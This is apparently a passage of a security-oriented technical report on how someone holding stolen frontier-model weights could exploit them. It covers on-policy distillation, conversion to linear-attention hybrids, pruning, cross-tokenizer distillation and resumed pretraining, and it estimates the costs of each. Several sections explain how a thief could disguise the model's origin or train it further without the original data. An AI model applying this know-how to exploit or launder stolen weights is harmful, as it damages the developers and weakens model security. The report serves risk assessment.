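The reverse divergence mainly penalizes a student for writing what the teacher wouldn't, whereas the forward divergence mainly penalizes it for missing what the teacher might write. The usual argument for the reverse form is that a small student can't copy everything a large teacher might write, so it does better to concentrate its probability on a few good continuations than to spread it over all of them.

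Experiments have given conflicting results on which direction works better. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, tried both on a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that scored 36.7% on the AIME 2025 mathematics contest before training. After 50 training steps, it scored 43.9% with the forward divergence and 37.5% with the reverse. Chang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes*, found the reverse slightly better for models that handle both images and text, averaging 69.8 points across benchmarks against 69.4 for the forward.

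Chang and colleagues also measured the benefit of using the student's own text. The student scored 67.6 before distillation. Training on fixed responses from the teachers raised its score to 68.6, and training on its own responses instead raised it to 69.8, so more than half of the 2.2-point gain came from using the student's own responses.

### A score for every token

Reinforcement learning also trains a model on its own attempts, but it often gives one reward for a whole answer. In GRPO, a common method, the model answers each problem several times and a program marks each answer right or wrong. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, divides by the group's standard deviation, and applies the result to every token in that answer. So when an answer goes wrong at "78", the algorithm also penalizes the correct "340". If the answers in a group are all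 right or all wrong, the group provides no training signal.

In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, more than half of GRPO's batches for a 1.7-billion-parameter model were giving no signal within 100 steps. They also tried a form of on-policy distillation that used a copy of the student as the teacher and showed it a worked solution. For each problem, the distilled student wrote one response of up to 1,024 tokens, while GRPO used eight responses of up to about 16,000 tokens each. Averaged over three mathematics contests, the distilled student reached 43.4% at its best and the GRPO student 37.7%. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the scores were 64.8% with distillation and 64.0% with GRPO.

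*How Should Teachers Be Prepared?* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger advantage with a separate, stronger teacher. Its 1.7-billion-parameter student started at 22.5% on a set of eight mathematics benchmarks. GRPO raised the student's score to 30.8%, and distillation from a 4-billion-parameter teacher raised it to 39.4%.

Scoring every token gives more information than a single reward, but some of it is misleading. *SFT, RL, and On-Policy Distillation Through a Distributional Lens*, a personal blog post, points out that a large difference between teacher and student may concern only style, while a check of the final answer is less biased. Zhao and colleagues found that their models disagreed more about connecting phrases than about mathematics, and they had to cap each token's contribution to keep style from dominating the training.

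On-policy distillation also requires a teacher that already has the ability being taught. The developer of a stolen model has usually trained that ability into it, using reinforcement learning tasks and grading programs that the thief doesn't get. The thief can still benefit from that work, because on-policy distillation needs only prompts, and the teacher's probabilities replace the graders. They do so even for tasks such as writing a report, where no program can check the answer.

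### What it costs

In the best-known cost comparison, on-policy distillation took 1,800 GPU hours (hours of work by one AI chip) and reinforcement learning took 17,920. At an assumed $3 per GPU hour, that is about $5,400 against $54,000. Maginative's *Thinking Machines Claims 30x Cost Cut for Training AI Models* attributes the GPU-hour figures to Thinking Machines, along with a score of 70% on the AIME 2024 contest. The hours probably come from the technical report on Alibaba's Qwen3 models, whose recipe Thinking Machines reproduced, so the score may belong to a different run.

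Other estimates of the saving are higher. The figure in the article's headline is 30 times, and *On Policy Distillation* (2026), a personal blog post with nearly the same title as the company's, credits Thinking Machines with a gain of 50 to 100 times over reinforcement learning. These multiples depend on what is compared, such as chip hours, arithmetic or training steps. The tenfold saving in GPU hours is the most useful for estimating a bill.

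Comparisons between the two methods usually leave out the cost of making the teacher, which a thief doesn't have to pay.

A larger run would still take little compute compared with pretraining. Suppose the student has 30 billion parameters and the stolen teacher has 100 billion active parameters. For each token, the student uses 60 billion FLOP to write it and 180 billion to train on it, and the teacher uses 200 billion to score it. With 200 updates of 512 responses, each 10,000 tokens long, the run covers about a billion tokens and takes 4.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Distilling the same pair over 2 trillion tokens of ordinary text takes 7.6 × 10²³ FLOP, about 1,700 times as much. At 40% of its rated speed, one H100 chip would do the arithmetic for the smaller run in about 310 hours. The real time would be several times longer, because writing text one token at a time uses chips inefficiently.

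Chang and colleagues report a training run that used roughly this much compute. Their student had 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active, and learned from five teachers of the same size. Fifty updates on 25,600 prompts took 89 GPU hours on Nvidia's H200 chips. Memory is a harder requirement for a thief to meet, because the stolen model has to be available throughout the run, alongside everything needed to train the student.

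The low cost applies to a student that can already attempt the tasks, so a thief would first have to pretrain one or start from an open-weight model.

### One probability or the whole distribution

The form of on-policy distillation that needs the least compute uses only the teacher's probability for the token the student wrote. On average this gives the same result as the full reverse divergence, but individual scores vary a lot. In the earlier example with four tokens, the teacher's probabilities were 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01, and the student's were 0.40, 0.40, 0.10 and 0.10. The reverse divergence is about 0.29. A single sampled token gives a score of +0.56, −0.69, −0.11 or −2.30, depending on which one the student wrote. The standard deviation of these scores is about 0.87, three times the size of the average.

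A single probability also gives no information about the alternatives. When the student writes "78", the teacher's low score for it doesn't show that "68" was the teacher's most likely token. Training on the full distribution lowers the student's probability of "78" and raises its probability of "68" in one update.

Two large models from 2026 show developers making opposite choices. DeepSeek (2026) compared whole distributions when it trained its V4 models, the larger of which has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active. It first made specialists in areas such as mathematics, coding and instruction following by fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It then trained a single student on its own responses, using more than ten of these specialists as teachers. The loss was a weighted sum of reverse divergences:

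loss = Σ_k w_k KL(q ‖ p_k)

where p_k is the distribution of teacher k and w_k its weight. This stage entirely replaced the mixed reinforcement learning that DeepSeek had used for its previous version. DeepSeek's reason for using the full vocabulary was that estimates from sampled tokens vary too much and often make training unstable.

The vocabulary has more than 100,000 tokens, so the logits from all these teachers would take up too much space even on disk. DeepSeek instead stored the teachers' final hidden states and rebuilt the logits from them during training. A final hidden state is the row of several thousand values that represents a position just before the model's last step, in which a table of weights called the prediction head turns the row into logits. DeepSeek sorted the training examples by teacher so that it had to load each prediction head only once per batch, and kept the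 teachers' other weights in central storage until it needed them.

A hidden state of 8,000 values at 2 bytes each takes up 16 kilobytes, compared with 256 kilobytes for the logits of a 128,000-token vocabulary. For the billion-token run above, storing hidden states instead of logits reduces the total from 256 terabytes to 16, and the thief could delete the data after each update. Unlike keeping only the highest scores, this method loses no information. It requires the teacher's hidden states and prediction head, both of which a thief would have.

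The LoongSage Team (2026) built a similar system into an open-source training framework. It rebuilds the logits for a small part of each batch at a time, uses them, and immediately frees the memory. In a test with a 30-billion-parameter student and two teachers on eight chips, it used about 17 gigabytes more peak memory per chip than reinforcement learning on the same student. A thief could therefore start from public software, at least for model designs the framework supports.

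Motif Technologies' *Motif 3* (2026) describes the option that takes fewer resources. The model has 314 billion parameters, 13.2 billion of them active. It learned from seven specialist teachers, and for each token the student wrote, the relevant teacher supplied only that token's log probability. The company's software could also use full probability distributions, but the company did not use them for this model. It also turned off all grading of the answers at this stage, so the student learned only from the teachers' scores.

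Zhao and colleagues compared the two forms on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They counted a problem as solved if at least one of eight attempts was right. Chang and colleagues made a similar comparison and added a middle option, which uses only the 16 tokens to which the student assigns the highest probability.

| Test | Sampled token only | Student's top 16 tokens | Full vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
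| Zhao and colleagues, AIME 2025 | 82.1 | not tested | 84.1 |
| Zhao and colleagues, HMMT 2025 | 57.3 | not tested | 60.0 |
| Chang and colleagues, benchmark average | 68.1 | 69.6 | 69.4 |

Full distributions scored higher than sampled tokens in every row, but the first two rows are weak evidence. AIME and HMMT, another mathematics contest, have about 30 problems each, so the gaps are smaller than one problem. The full-vocabulary version also appears to have used the forward divergence and the sampled version the reverse, which could explain part of the difference. Zhao and colleagues note that full distributions take more memory because the software must store scores for the whole vocabulary at every position.

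The result from Chang and colleagues is stronger because it covers 19 benchmarks, and repeated evaluations of the same model rarely differed by more than 0.1 points. Scoring only the sampled tokens improved the student by 0.5 points, while scoring the full vocabulary improved it by 1.8. Scoring the top 16 tokens worked as well as scoring the full vocabulary, so a thief could probably get most of the benefit without DeepSeek's engineering.

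### The access it requires

On-policy distillation needs the teacher to process the student's response as if the teacher had written it, even if the response is half finished, wrong or in a style the teacher would never use. The training algorithm also needs the teacher's probability for each token in that response. Someone who holds the weights can get both with one forward pass. A service that returns only written answers provides neither, so methods that work with such services have to train a substitute for the teacher's scores.

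A service that listed only the few most likely tokens at each position would still omit some probabilities that the student's update needs. Hugging Face's *distilling 100b models 40x faster with trl* explains that the shortened form of the reverse divergence uses the student's most likely tokens rather than the teacher's. The most informative cases are those where the student strongly prefers a token that the teacher rates as very unlikely. In the multiplication example, "78" might not appear in the teacher's top five or even its top twenty, so the service would not report its probability.

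The teacher also has to keep scoring new text, because the student changes with each update and earlier scores gradually become less relevant. A customer would have to send the developer a constant stream of a rival model's flawed answers, while a thief can do the scoring privately. As with full-logit distillation, though, the student normally has to use the teacher's tokenizer.

### Where it fails

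The method assumes that the teacher's scores are reliable at every point in the student's text. In the multiplication example, a student that has written 340 and 78 will probably add them to get 418. The teacher may rate "418" as very likely because it is the correct sum, even though it is the wrong answer to the problem. In that case, the teacher's scores penalize the original mistake but reward the student for carrying it through.

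Ma and colleagues measured how much less accurate a teacher becomes when it has to continue a student's text. Their 4-billion-parameter teacher solved 57.8% of problems from scratch, but 53.7% when it continued attempts begun by the 1.7-billion-parameter student. More reinforcement learning on ordinary problems raised the first figure to 61.6% but the second to only 54.2%. Students of the improved teacher scored 39.4%, slightly below the 40.0% for students of the original, so a stronger model is not necessarily a better teacher here, as with full-logit distillation.

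To address this, they trained the teacher to rescue the student's unfinished attempts. The teacher's success rate at continuing them rose to 56.7%, and the student's score rose to 41.3%. The student reached 47.7% when the teacher also took over the writing for short stretches. A thief could do the same with a stolen model, but a paying customer could not. Training the teacher would require problems with checkable answers and, for a very large teacher, far more memory than scoring does.

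With several teachers, the training algorithm can give more weight to whichever one is most reliable at a given point. *Distill What You Trust* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) estimates reliability from how far each specialist teacher's probabilities have moved from those of the checkpoint it was trained from. In experiments with 3-billion-parameter models, this closed 91.5% of the gap between the student and its teachers, compared with 54.4% for the best alternative that also didn't use topic labels. A thief with only the finished model could not use this method, because it requires the earlier checkpoint.

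Scoring works less well on long responses. According to *On Policy Distillation*, later research found that scores based on sampled tokens are unreliable on long tasks. Zhao and colleagues saw no consistent benefit from extending the student's responses from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens. They attribute this to the next token becoming more predictable to the teacher as a response goes on, which leaves less to correct. This is a serious limitation for a thief who wants a model that can work on its own for hours, an ability that accounts for much of the best models' value.

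A large gap in ability between student and teacher causes a different problem. If the student never makes a promising start, the teacher's scores can only favor one bad continuation over another. The teacher's full distribution shows better next tokens, but only at points the student reaches. The usual remedy is to fine-tune the student on the teacher's written answers first. The starting point made a large difference in Chang and colleagues' experiments. A student that started from the general base model reached 67.7 after 200 updates, while one that started from an average of the specialists' weights reached 69.8 after 50. A thief whose student has a different design can't average its weights with those of the stolen model.

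The teacher's similarity to the student matters as well as its strength. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* finds that, for distillation to succeed, the two models must reason in compatible ways and the teacher must offer abilities that the student did not encounter in training. A stolen frontier model would easily meet the second condition for most students. It is harder to predict whether it would meet the first, because an unrelated developer may have trained it to reason in a very different style.

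A student can learn to score well without getting better. For instance, language models tend to assign high probability to repeated text, so the stolen model might barely penalize a student that is stuck in a loop. Ma and colleagues cite research on "teacher hacking", in which a student moves closer to an imperfect teacher but further from the behavior the teacher was meant to represent. The effect appeared when students trained on a fixed set of text, so training on fresh responses may reduce the risk.

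Milder signs of the same thing appear in on-policy training. In the test by the LoongSage Team, the student's success at its tasks rose quickly and then declined slightly. In the main run by Chang and colleagues, benchmark scores stopped improving after 50 updates, although the student kept getting closer to its teachers for another 150. A thief could not tell when to stop from the distillation loss alone, and would need a separate set of tasks with known answers.

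## Moving the stolen model's abilities into a different architecture or tokenizer

A thief may want to move the stolen model's abilities into a different design. The most likely reason is cost, because a design that needs less memory for long texts can serve more users from the same chips. The thief might also want a smaller model, one that suits chips other than the developer's, or one that their software already supports. Changing the design also makes the model's origin less obvious.

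Distillation on output probabilities can transfer abilities to a model of any design, but it takes a lot of text if the new model starts from random weights. Someone who has the weights can instead keep most of the stolen model and replace only the parts that have to differ. The evidence comes from open-weight models with at most 72 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for much larger ones.

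### Standard and linear attention

Each layer of a standard language model, or transformer, has two main parts. A feed-forward block processes each token separately, and an attention block brings in information from earlier tokens. The attention block computes a query q, a key k and a value v for every token, each a row of d numbers. Its output for token t is

o_t = Σ_i a(t,i) v_i, where a(t,i) = exp(q_t · k_i / √d) / Σ_j exp(q_t · k_j / √d)

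and both sums run over all tokens up to t. The output is an average of the values so far, with most of the weight on tokens whose keys match the current query. The model has to store every earlier key and value, so its memory use and its work per token grow with the length of the text.

Linear attention keeps a table S of fixed size instead:

S_t = S_{t−1} + v_t k_tᵀ

o_t = S_t q_t

Newer versions, such as Gated DeltaNet, also fade old entries and overwrite outdated ones. Memory and work per token stay constant, but a fixed-size table can't hold every detail of a long text. Hybrid models therefore keep standard attention in some layers and use linear attention in the rest. *On-Policy Attention Linearization* (Raje, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) replaced 75% of the attention layers in two open-weight models. At a length of 128,000 tokens, the hybrids needed about a quarter as much memory for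 earlier text and produced up to twice as many tokens per second.

A stolen model may already be a hybrid, like recent open-weight models such as Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3. Converting it would then save less, and the methods below were designed for standard transformers.

### How the conversion works

Several recent methods build on a recipe from Goldstein, Alcaide and colleagues (2025), in *RADLADS*, which replaces all the standard attention in a model. It has four steps:

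1. Copy the model, but put new attention blocks in place of the old ones. The old query, key, value and output weights go into the matching places in the new blocks. Weights with no counterpart, such as those that control how fast the memory fades, get default values.
2. Give each new block the same input as the block it replaces, and train it to reduce the squared distance between their outputs. This takes about 100 million tokens.
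3. Train the whole converted model to match the original's output probabilities, using the KL divergence. This takes about 500 million tokens and corrects errors that build up from layer to layer.
4. Train on passages of about 16,000 tokens with the ordinary next-token loss and no teacher, for another 100 million tokens.

When Goldstein and colleagues skipped the second step, the model was much worse, and longer training did not close the gap. Starting the new blocks from random weights did less damage than they expected. They take this as a sign that most factual knowledge is stored in the feed-forward blocks, which the conversion keeps.

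The default values in the first step waste training because the new blocks' memory initially fades at the wrong speed. *Taylor-Calibrate* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets the speed from the original model's attention patterns. If part of an attention block looks back d tokens on average, its replacement should lose half its memory over d tokens, so it keeps a fraction exp(−ln 2 / d) at each step. For a look-back of 100 tokens, that is 99.3%. A similar rule sets how strongly each new token changes the memory, based on how concentrated the attention is.

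After this calibration and a short round of layer matching, models needed 4.9 to 9.2 times fewer training tokens to reach the same quality as after naive conversion. Most of the benefit comes early in training. After 700 million tokens, a converted Qwen3-8B averaged 70.0 on short-text tests with calibration and 69.4 without it. The original averaged 70.7.

In a hybrid, it also matters which layers keep standard attention. In *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right*, Chen, Thai and colleagues (2026) tested replacing one layer at a time, then kept standard attention in the quarter of layers whose replacement hurt recall most relative to common-sense reasoning. A 1.7-billion-parameter model converted this way found an item hidden in a 32,000-token text 94% of the time, compared with 68% when the remaining attention layers were evenly spaced and 2% when there were none.

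### What conversion costs

The table compares the four methods. The last column gives scores on tests of finding information in long texts. These tests differ in difficulty, so only the two scores within a row are comparable.

| Method | Largest model converted | Standard attention kept | Training tokens | Long-text score, original → converted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldstein and colleagues | 72B | none | 0.35–0.7 billion | 69.7 → 16.5 (7B model) |
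| Chen and colleagues | 8B | 25% of layers | 2.3 billion | 99.9 → 94.1 (1.7B model) |
| Zhou and colleagues | 8B | some layers | 0.7 billion | 94.0 → 76.7 (8B model) |
| Raje and colleagues | 7B | 25% of layers | 3 billion | 99.9 → 100.0 (4B model) |

These are tiny amounts of text compared with pretraining. Goldstein and colleagues report using less than 0.005% of the tokens used to train the original models, and Chen and colleagues report using less than 0.01%. Earlier methods for making hybrids needed between 7 billion and 400 billion tokens. Converting the 72-billion-parameter model took eight AMD chips less than three days and cost under $2,000.

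For the hypothetical trillion-parameter model with 50 billion active parameters, a run like Raje and colleagues' would take about 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP. That covers training the student on 3 billion tokens, scoring them with the original, and generating the 2 billion that the student writes itself. It is about 1/4,000 of the pretraining compute, or roughly 1,000 hours on one H100 at 40% of its rated speed. Memory would be the larger obstacle, because training the student with the original loaded alongside it would take about 225 H100s.

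The estimate assumes that the method works at that size without changes. Goldstein and colleagues found that a common component of linear attention made training unstable in models with about 14 billion parameters or more, and had to design around it. They warn that each new architecture needs careful testing.

### What gets lost

Conversion loses more ability on harder tasks than short tests suggest. The 72-billion-parameter conversion scored 77.5 on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, against 83.4 for the original, and it matched or beat the original on several common-sense tests. On harder tasks, a converted 7-billion-parameter model solved 61.4% of GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, against 85.9% for the original, and scored 50.0% on a programming test, against 79.9%.

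A converted reasoning model also gained little from being allowed longer answers. When Goldstein and colleagues raised the limit from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens, the original model's score on a mathematics test rose from 41.4% to 59.9%, but the converted model's rose only from 25.9% to 27.6%.

The fixed-size memory, rather than the conversion itself, is probably the main cause of the loss. Goldstein and colleagues used the same method to give another model Softpick attention, a variant that still looks back at every earlier token. The converted model scored 85.7% on GSM8K, against 86.1% for the original, and did slightly better than the original at programming. A thief who needs a different kind of attention for software reasons may therefore lose very little, while one who wants to process long texts with less computing power loses more.

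Keeping a quarter of the attention layers isn't enough by itself to preserve the original model's abilities. Raje and colleagues tested such a hybrid, which Chen and colleagues had made from Qwen3-4B. It averaged 58% on retrieval tasks that the original solved almost perfectly, and scored 6.4% on mathematics, where the original scored 58.5%. Chen and colleagues had reported much better retrieval, but on easier tasks, in which the model has to find a single item hidden in the text.

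Part of the loss in mathematics may come from the training text. Chen and colleagues converted their models by training on educational web pages, and they warn that this can weaken instruction following and other behavior from post-training. Goldstein and colleagues found that a reasoning model converted on web text fell into loops, which stopped when they replaced 10% of the text with worked reasoning. A thief who steals a finished assistant would therefore want conversations and reasoning in the training text, and could have the stolen model write them.

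Raje and colleagues recovered much more by adding on-policy distillation. After 1 billion tokens of layer matching and ordinary distillation, the converted model wrote 2 billion tokens, and the original scored each one. Responses started at 512 tokens and doubled in length whenever progress stalled, up to 32,000 tokens. Training on its own output matters more for a linear-attention model than for most students, because a mistake also corrupts the compressed memory that every later token depends on.

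A comparison with fixed text supports this explanation. With 400 million tokens in this last stage, the model scored 33.3% on the AIME 2024 mathematics contest when it trained on its own writing, 17.5% when it trained on the original model's writing, and 17.1% when it trained on text from existing datasets.

At the end of training, the converted Qwen model averaged 67.6% on mathematics, against 81.1% for the original, and a converted model from the Chinese company Xiaomi averaged 72.2%, against 77.3%. The losses were largest on the hardest problems. On AIME 2024, the Qwen conversion scored 52.5% and the original 73.8%, though the conversion's scores were still improving late in training. The conversions also lost some common-sense reasoning ability, keeping 87% and 94% of the originals' performance.

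### Making the model smaller

Pruning makes a model smaller by removing parts of it. The thief runs the stolen model on sample text and estimates how much each part contributes, for example from the size of its output or from how much worse the model performs without it. The thief then deletes the least useful parts and repairs what remains by training it to imitate the intact model.

The best parts to remove depend on which resources the thief wants to save. Removing whole layers reduces memory, computing time and the size of the key-value cache. Removing attention heads, the parallel units within an attention block, mainly shrinks that block and can shrink the cache. Removing experts saves memory but little computation, as long as each token still passes through the same number of them.

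Pruning deletes stored knowledge, while conversion to linear attention mostly preserves it, so heavy pruning requires much more retraining. In its distillation experiment, Baidu trained the pruned student on 1.4 trillion tokens, 2,000 times the most that Goldstein and colleagues used. At the student's final size of 4.5 billion active parameters, training on that many tokens takes at least 3.8 × 10²² FLOP, or about 26,000 hours on one H100, excluding the teacher and the larger intermediate models.

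The student was still weak at hard mathematics after all that repair. A thief could prune a stolen frontier model the way Nvidia and Mistral prune their own, but the result would have to compete with good small models that anyone can download.

### When the tokenizers differ

Layer matching and pruning keep the stolen model's tokenizer. A thief who trains a new student model can also give it that tokenizer, since the file comes with the weights. A tokenizer mismatch becomes a problem when the thief wants to improve a model they already have, or to avoid a vocabulary that could be traced to the developer.

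One tokenizer may treat "Hundreds" as a single token while another splits it into "Hund" and "reds", so one model has finished the word when the other is halfway through it. The models also assign probabilities to different sets of tokens, so the KL divergence between them is undefined. Most remedies first find the places in the text where both tokenizers have a boundary, but they differ in what they compare there.

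#### Comparing sorted probabilities

Universal Logit Distillation, an early remedy, sorts each model's token probabilities from highest to lowest and compares them rank by rank. This ignores which tokens the probabilities belong to. If the teacher gives "Canberra" 88% and "Sydney" 12%, a student that swaps the two percentages has a loss of zero.

GOLD, a method from Hugging Face, directly compares the probabilities of tokens that are in both vocabularies. It sorts the rest by probability and pairs them by rank. Sreenivas, Hanasoge and colleagues (2026) showed in *X-Token* that this method can produce a worse student than training without a teacher. They trained a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on about 94 billion tokens, with Qwen3-4B as its teacher. Llama's tokenizer has single tokens for numbers such as "201", while Qwen's splits them into digits, so none of Llama's 1,100 two- and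 three-digit numbers had a match. The direct comparison pushed their probabilities down, and the sorting paired them with unrelated tokens. The student solved 2.6% of GSM8K, against 10.3% after the same training without a teacher.

#### Matching the likelihood of spans

*Universal Cross-Tokenizer Distillation via Approximate Likelihood Matching* (Minixhofer, Vulić and Ponti, 2025) uses a loss that compares the probabilities the teacher and student give to the same stretch of text. If the teacher gives "Hund" a probability of 0.6 and then "reds" 0.9, it gives the whole word 0.54. A student with a single token for "Hundreds" might give it 0.30. The loss compares (0.54, 0.46) with (0.30, 0.70), where the second number in each pair is the probability of anything else. If the loss is the KL divergence, it is about 0.12.

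This works for any two tokenizers, even if one of them splits text into single bytes. But it gives the student one number per stretch of text instead of a probability for every token in the vocabulary. When Minixhofer and colleagues distilled an 8-billion-parameter mathematics model into a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, the student averaged 53.3% on two mathematics tests, compared with 74.6% for the teacher. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same text gave 51.7%, so the teacher's probabilities added 1.6 points.

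#### Projecting one vocabulary onto the other

Sreenivas and colleagues translate the student's probabilities into the teacher's vocabulary with a table of weights. A student token that also exists in the teacher's vocabulary maps to itself. Any other token maps to the pieces the teacher's tokenizer would split it into, weighted in the proportions 0.9, 0.09, 0.009 and so on. Most of the probability of "201" therefore goes to "2", the token the teacher would produce next. Training can then use the ordinary KL divergence between the two models, and can also adjust the table's weights.

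With this projection, the Llama student solved 15.5% of GSM8K. It averaged 38.9% over five tests, compared with 35.0% for GOLD and 36.6% for ordinary training without a teacher. The Qwen teacher averaged 66.4%, so distillation closed only about 7% of the gap left after ordinary training. Each training step took 27% longer than with a shared tokenizer.

No single loss was best for every teacher. Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, like Llama, keeps short numbers whole, and with it as the teacher, a relaxed version of GOLD averaged 39.2%, compared with 37.5% for the projection. Sreenivas and colleagues choose between the two losses by checking whether the tokens that matter for a task have a match in the other vocabulary.

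#### Using the bytes that tokens share

*Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation via Byte-Prefix Marginalization* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) translates in the other direction, from the teacher's vocabulary to the student's. It assigns each teacher token's probability to the longest student token that matches the start of the teacher token's bytes.

Suppose the teacher has a token for "Hundreds" and the student has only "Hund" and "reds". If the teacher gives "Hundreds" a probability of 0.5 and "Hund" 0.1, the student's target for "Hund" is 0.6. After "Hund", the target for "reds" is 0.5 / 0.6, or about 0.83. Probability that fits no student token goes into a separate category, so the total remains 1. A student token that covers several teacher tokens needs an approximation, but in the experiments the calculation was exact at more than 99% of positions.

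Wang and colleagues combined this with on-policy distillation for a 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model. The table gives average scores, in percent, on six mathematics and programming benchmarks. "Best earlier logit method" is the best of sorting, GOLD and a method that compares only short stretches of text that both tokenizers can express.

| Teacher | Student before training | Teacher's text | Best earlier logit method | Byte-prefix method | Teacher's own score |
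|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7 | 33.8 | 35.3 | 39.0 | 67.4 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 24.7 | 34.9 | 34.2 | 41.5 | 63.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 24.7 | 26.4 | 32.8 | 38.7 | 65.4 |

The byte-prefix method closed 33.5% to 43.9% of the gap between student and teacher. It beat training on the teacher's text by 5 to 12 points, with the largest gain for the teacher whose tokenizer differed most from the student's. Not all of this gain comes from using the teacher's probabilities, because only the logit methods trained the student on text it had generated itself. The byte-prefix scores are also the best of three versions of the loss.

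An exact match can still teach the student the wrong thing. Tokenizers group the spaces in code differently, and with one teacher the student learned the teacher's grouping at the expense of correct indentation. The share of its programs that passed their tests fell from 49% to 9%, while its mathematics was unaffected. Leaving out positions that contained only spaces or tabs, about 3.5% of those in code, prevented the drop. A thief would need to test each kind of output to catch such a fault.

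#### Reducing the noise

Translating probabilities between vocabularies distorts them most for the thousands of unlikely tokens. *ACTD* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses only the teacher's 128 most likely tokens and penalizes the student for giving probability to any others. With three different teachers, the 1.7-billion-parameter student averaged 27% to 28% on five reasoning tests, compared with 23% to 25% for sorting and 22.5% for fine-tuning on the text alone. If this holds for larger models, the part of the teacher's output that survives translation takes little storage space.

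#### Changing the stolen model's tokenizer

A thief can also give the stolen model itself a new tokenizer. Minixhofer and colleagues did this with open-weight models by distilling the original into a copy with the new tokenizer. After about 0.6 billion tokens of training, the average score of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with Qwen's tokenizer fell from 59.3% to 58.6%. Its score on Chinese exam questions fell further, from 40.2% to 33.3%. A smaller Gemma model's average fell by 2.9 points. Moving the Llama model to single-byte tokens lowered its average to 52.0%.

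After one such conversion, the thief could use ordinary full-logit distillation for every student with the new tokenizer. That may be simpler than translating probabilities in each run, but it requires training the full stolen model, and any damage from the conversion carries over to the students.

### What each step requires

| Step | What it needs from the stolen model |
|---|---|
| Copying weights into a new design | Weights |
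| Matching new layers to old ones | Weights, to get each layer's output |
| Setting the new memory from attention patterns | Weights, to get the attention inside each layer |
| Pruning | Weights |
| Changing the model's own tokenizer | Weights |
| Distilling the whole model | Logits |
| Sorting, projection and byte-prefix marginalization | Logits for the full vocabulary or a long list of top tokens |
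| Matching the likelihood of spans | At least the probability of each token in a given text |

Converting a model to a different architecture with a few billion training tokens or less requires its weights, because the method depends on reusing the original model's feed-forward blocks and matching each new layer to the original. The steps that need only logits work for a student of any design, but according to Goldstein and colleagues, early attempts to distill a transformer into a linear-attention model with random starting weights took very long training.

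## Continuing to train the stolen model

A thief can also train the stolen model further instead of teaching a new one. This training can use new text, examples of the behavior the thief wants, or tasks with a reward. The model keeps its design and starts the training with all its existing abilities.

The evidence comes from open-weight models, small research models and one commercial case. In the commercial case, the coding company Cursor built its Composer models by further training someone else's trillion-parameter model with permission, which is the closest legal parallel to what a thief would do.

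### Three kinds of further training

Continued pretraining mainly adds knowledge, for example of an unusual programming language, a scientific field or events after the original training ended. Runs use anywhere from a few billion to more than a trillion tokens.

Fine-tuning mainly changes a model's behavior, by teaching it a format, a tone or a procedure from thousands of example responses, or sometimes a million. It is a poor way to teach facts, because each fact usually appears only a few times in the examples.

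Reinforcement learning mainly makes the model more reliable at tasks whose results a program can check, including tasks that take hundreds of steps. The model generates its own training text, so the thief needs tasks and graders instead of examples. Small runs make a few hundred updates on short mathematics problems, and the largest use as much compute as pretraining.

The table gives an example of each for the hypothetical model with a trillion parameters, 50 billion of them active. Its pretraining took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about 4.2 million hours on one H100 running at 40% of its rated speed.

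| Training | Example run | FLOP | H100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining | 1 trillion tokens | 3 × 10²³ | 208,000 |
| Fine-tuning | 100,000 examples of 2,000 tokens, three passes | 1.8 × 10²⁰ | 125 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1,000 updates, each on 2,048 attempts of 20,000 tokens | 1.6 × 10²² | 11,000 |

The last figure covers only the arithmetic. Generating 41 billion tokens and waiting for the programs that the model runs during training would make the real time several times longer. On-policy distillation from a stronger model can replace much of the reinforcement learning and use a fraction of the compute, but someone who has stolen one of the best models has no stronger model to use as a teacher.

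### Resuming pretraining

Someone who resumes pretraining with only the weights has to deal with the missing optimizer state and with a learning rate that has already fallen. The learning rate, η, scales every change to the weights. Adam, the most common optimizer, updates each weight w from its gradient g in three steps (leaving out some small corrections):

m ← β₁ m + (1 − β₁) g

v ← β₂ v + (1 − β₂) g²

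w ← w − η m / √v

Here m is a running average of the gradient and v is a running average of its square. When gradients from successive batches often have opposite signs, they mostly cancel out in m, and the weight moves only a little. A typical move is about 0.23η if the gradients are pure noise and β₁ has its usual value of 0.9.

A thief starts without the optimizer's running averages of the gradient (m) and the squared gradient (v), but this is a small obstacle. At the first update, m equals the current gradient g and √v equals its size, so every weight moves by the full learning rate η in a direction that depends on a single batch. These moves are about four times too large. The thief can compensate by starting with a tiny learning rate and raising it over several hundred updates. By then the averages have recovered, because m reflects roughly the last 10 batches and v the last 20 to 1,000,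 depending on β₂.

Developers usually lower the learning rate toward the end of pretraining, often to a tenth of its peak or less, which lets the weights settle. At that final rate, the model would learn very slowly from new text, so the thief has to raise the rate again, which researchers call re-warming, and then lower it a second time.

Re-warming the learning rate makes the model worse at first, even on text like its original training data, because larger steps push the weights away from the values they had reached. Most of this damage disappears when the rate falls again. Forgetting is a more lasting problem. If the new text is all computer code, the loss doesn't measure the model's French or chemistry, so updates that improve its code can overwrite both. The model forgets more when the learning rate is higher and when the new text differs more from the old.

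The usual remedy is to mix in data like the original, so that the training minimizes

(1 − r) × loss on new text + r × loss on old text

where r is the share of old text. Common choices run from a few percent to about half. With r at 20%, reading 80 billion tokens of new text means training on 100 billion in all, so the protection adds a quarter to the compute.

A thief does not have the original training data but can substitute public collections of web pages, books and code, which overlap heavily with what most developers use. Public data is a poorer substitute for the developer's own conversations and worked solutions, though the stolen model could write replacements for these. The thief can also keep an unchanged copy of the stolen model and penalize the new version when its output probabilities move away from the copy's. This requires an extra forward pass per token but none of the original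 data.

### Choosing the learning rate and batch size

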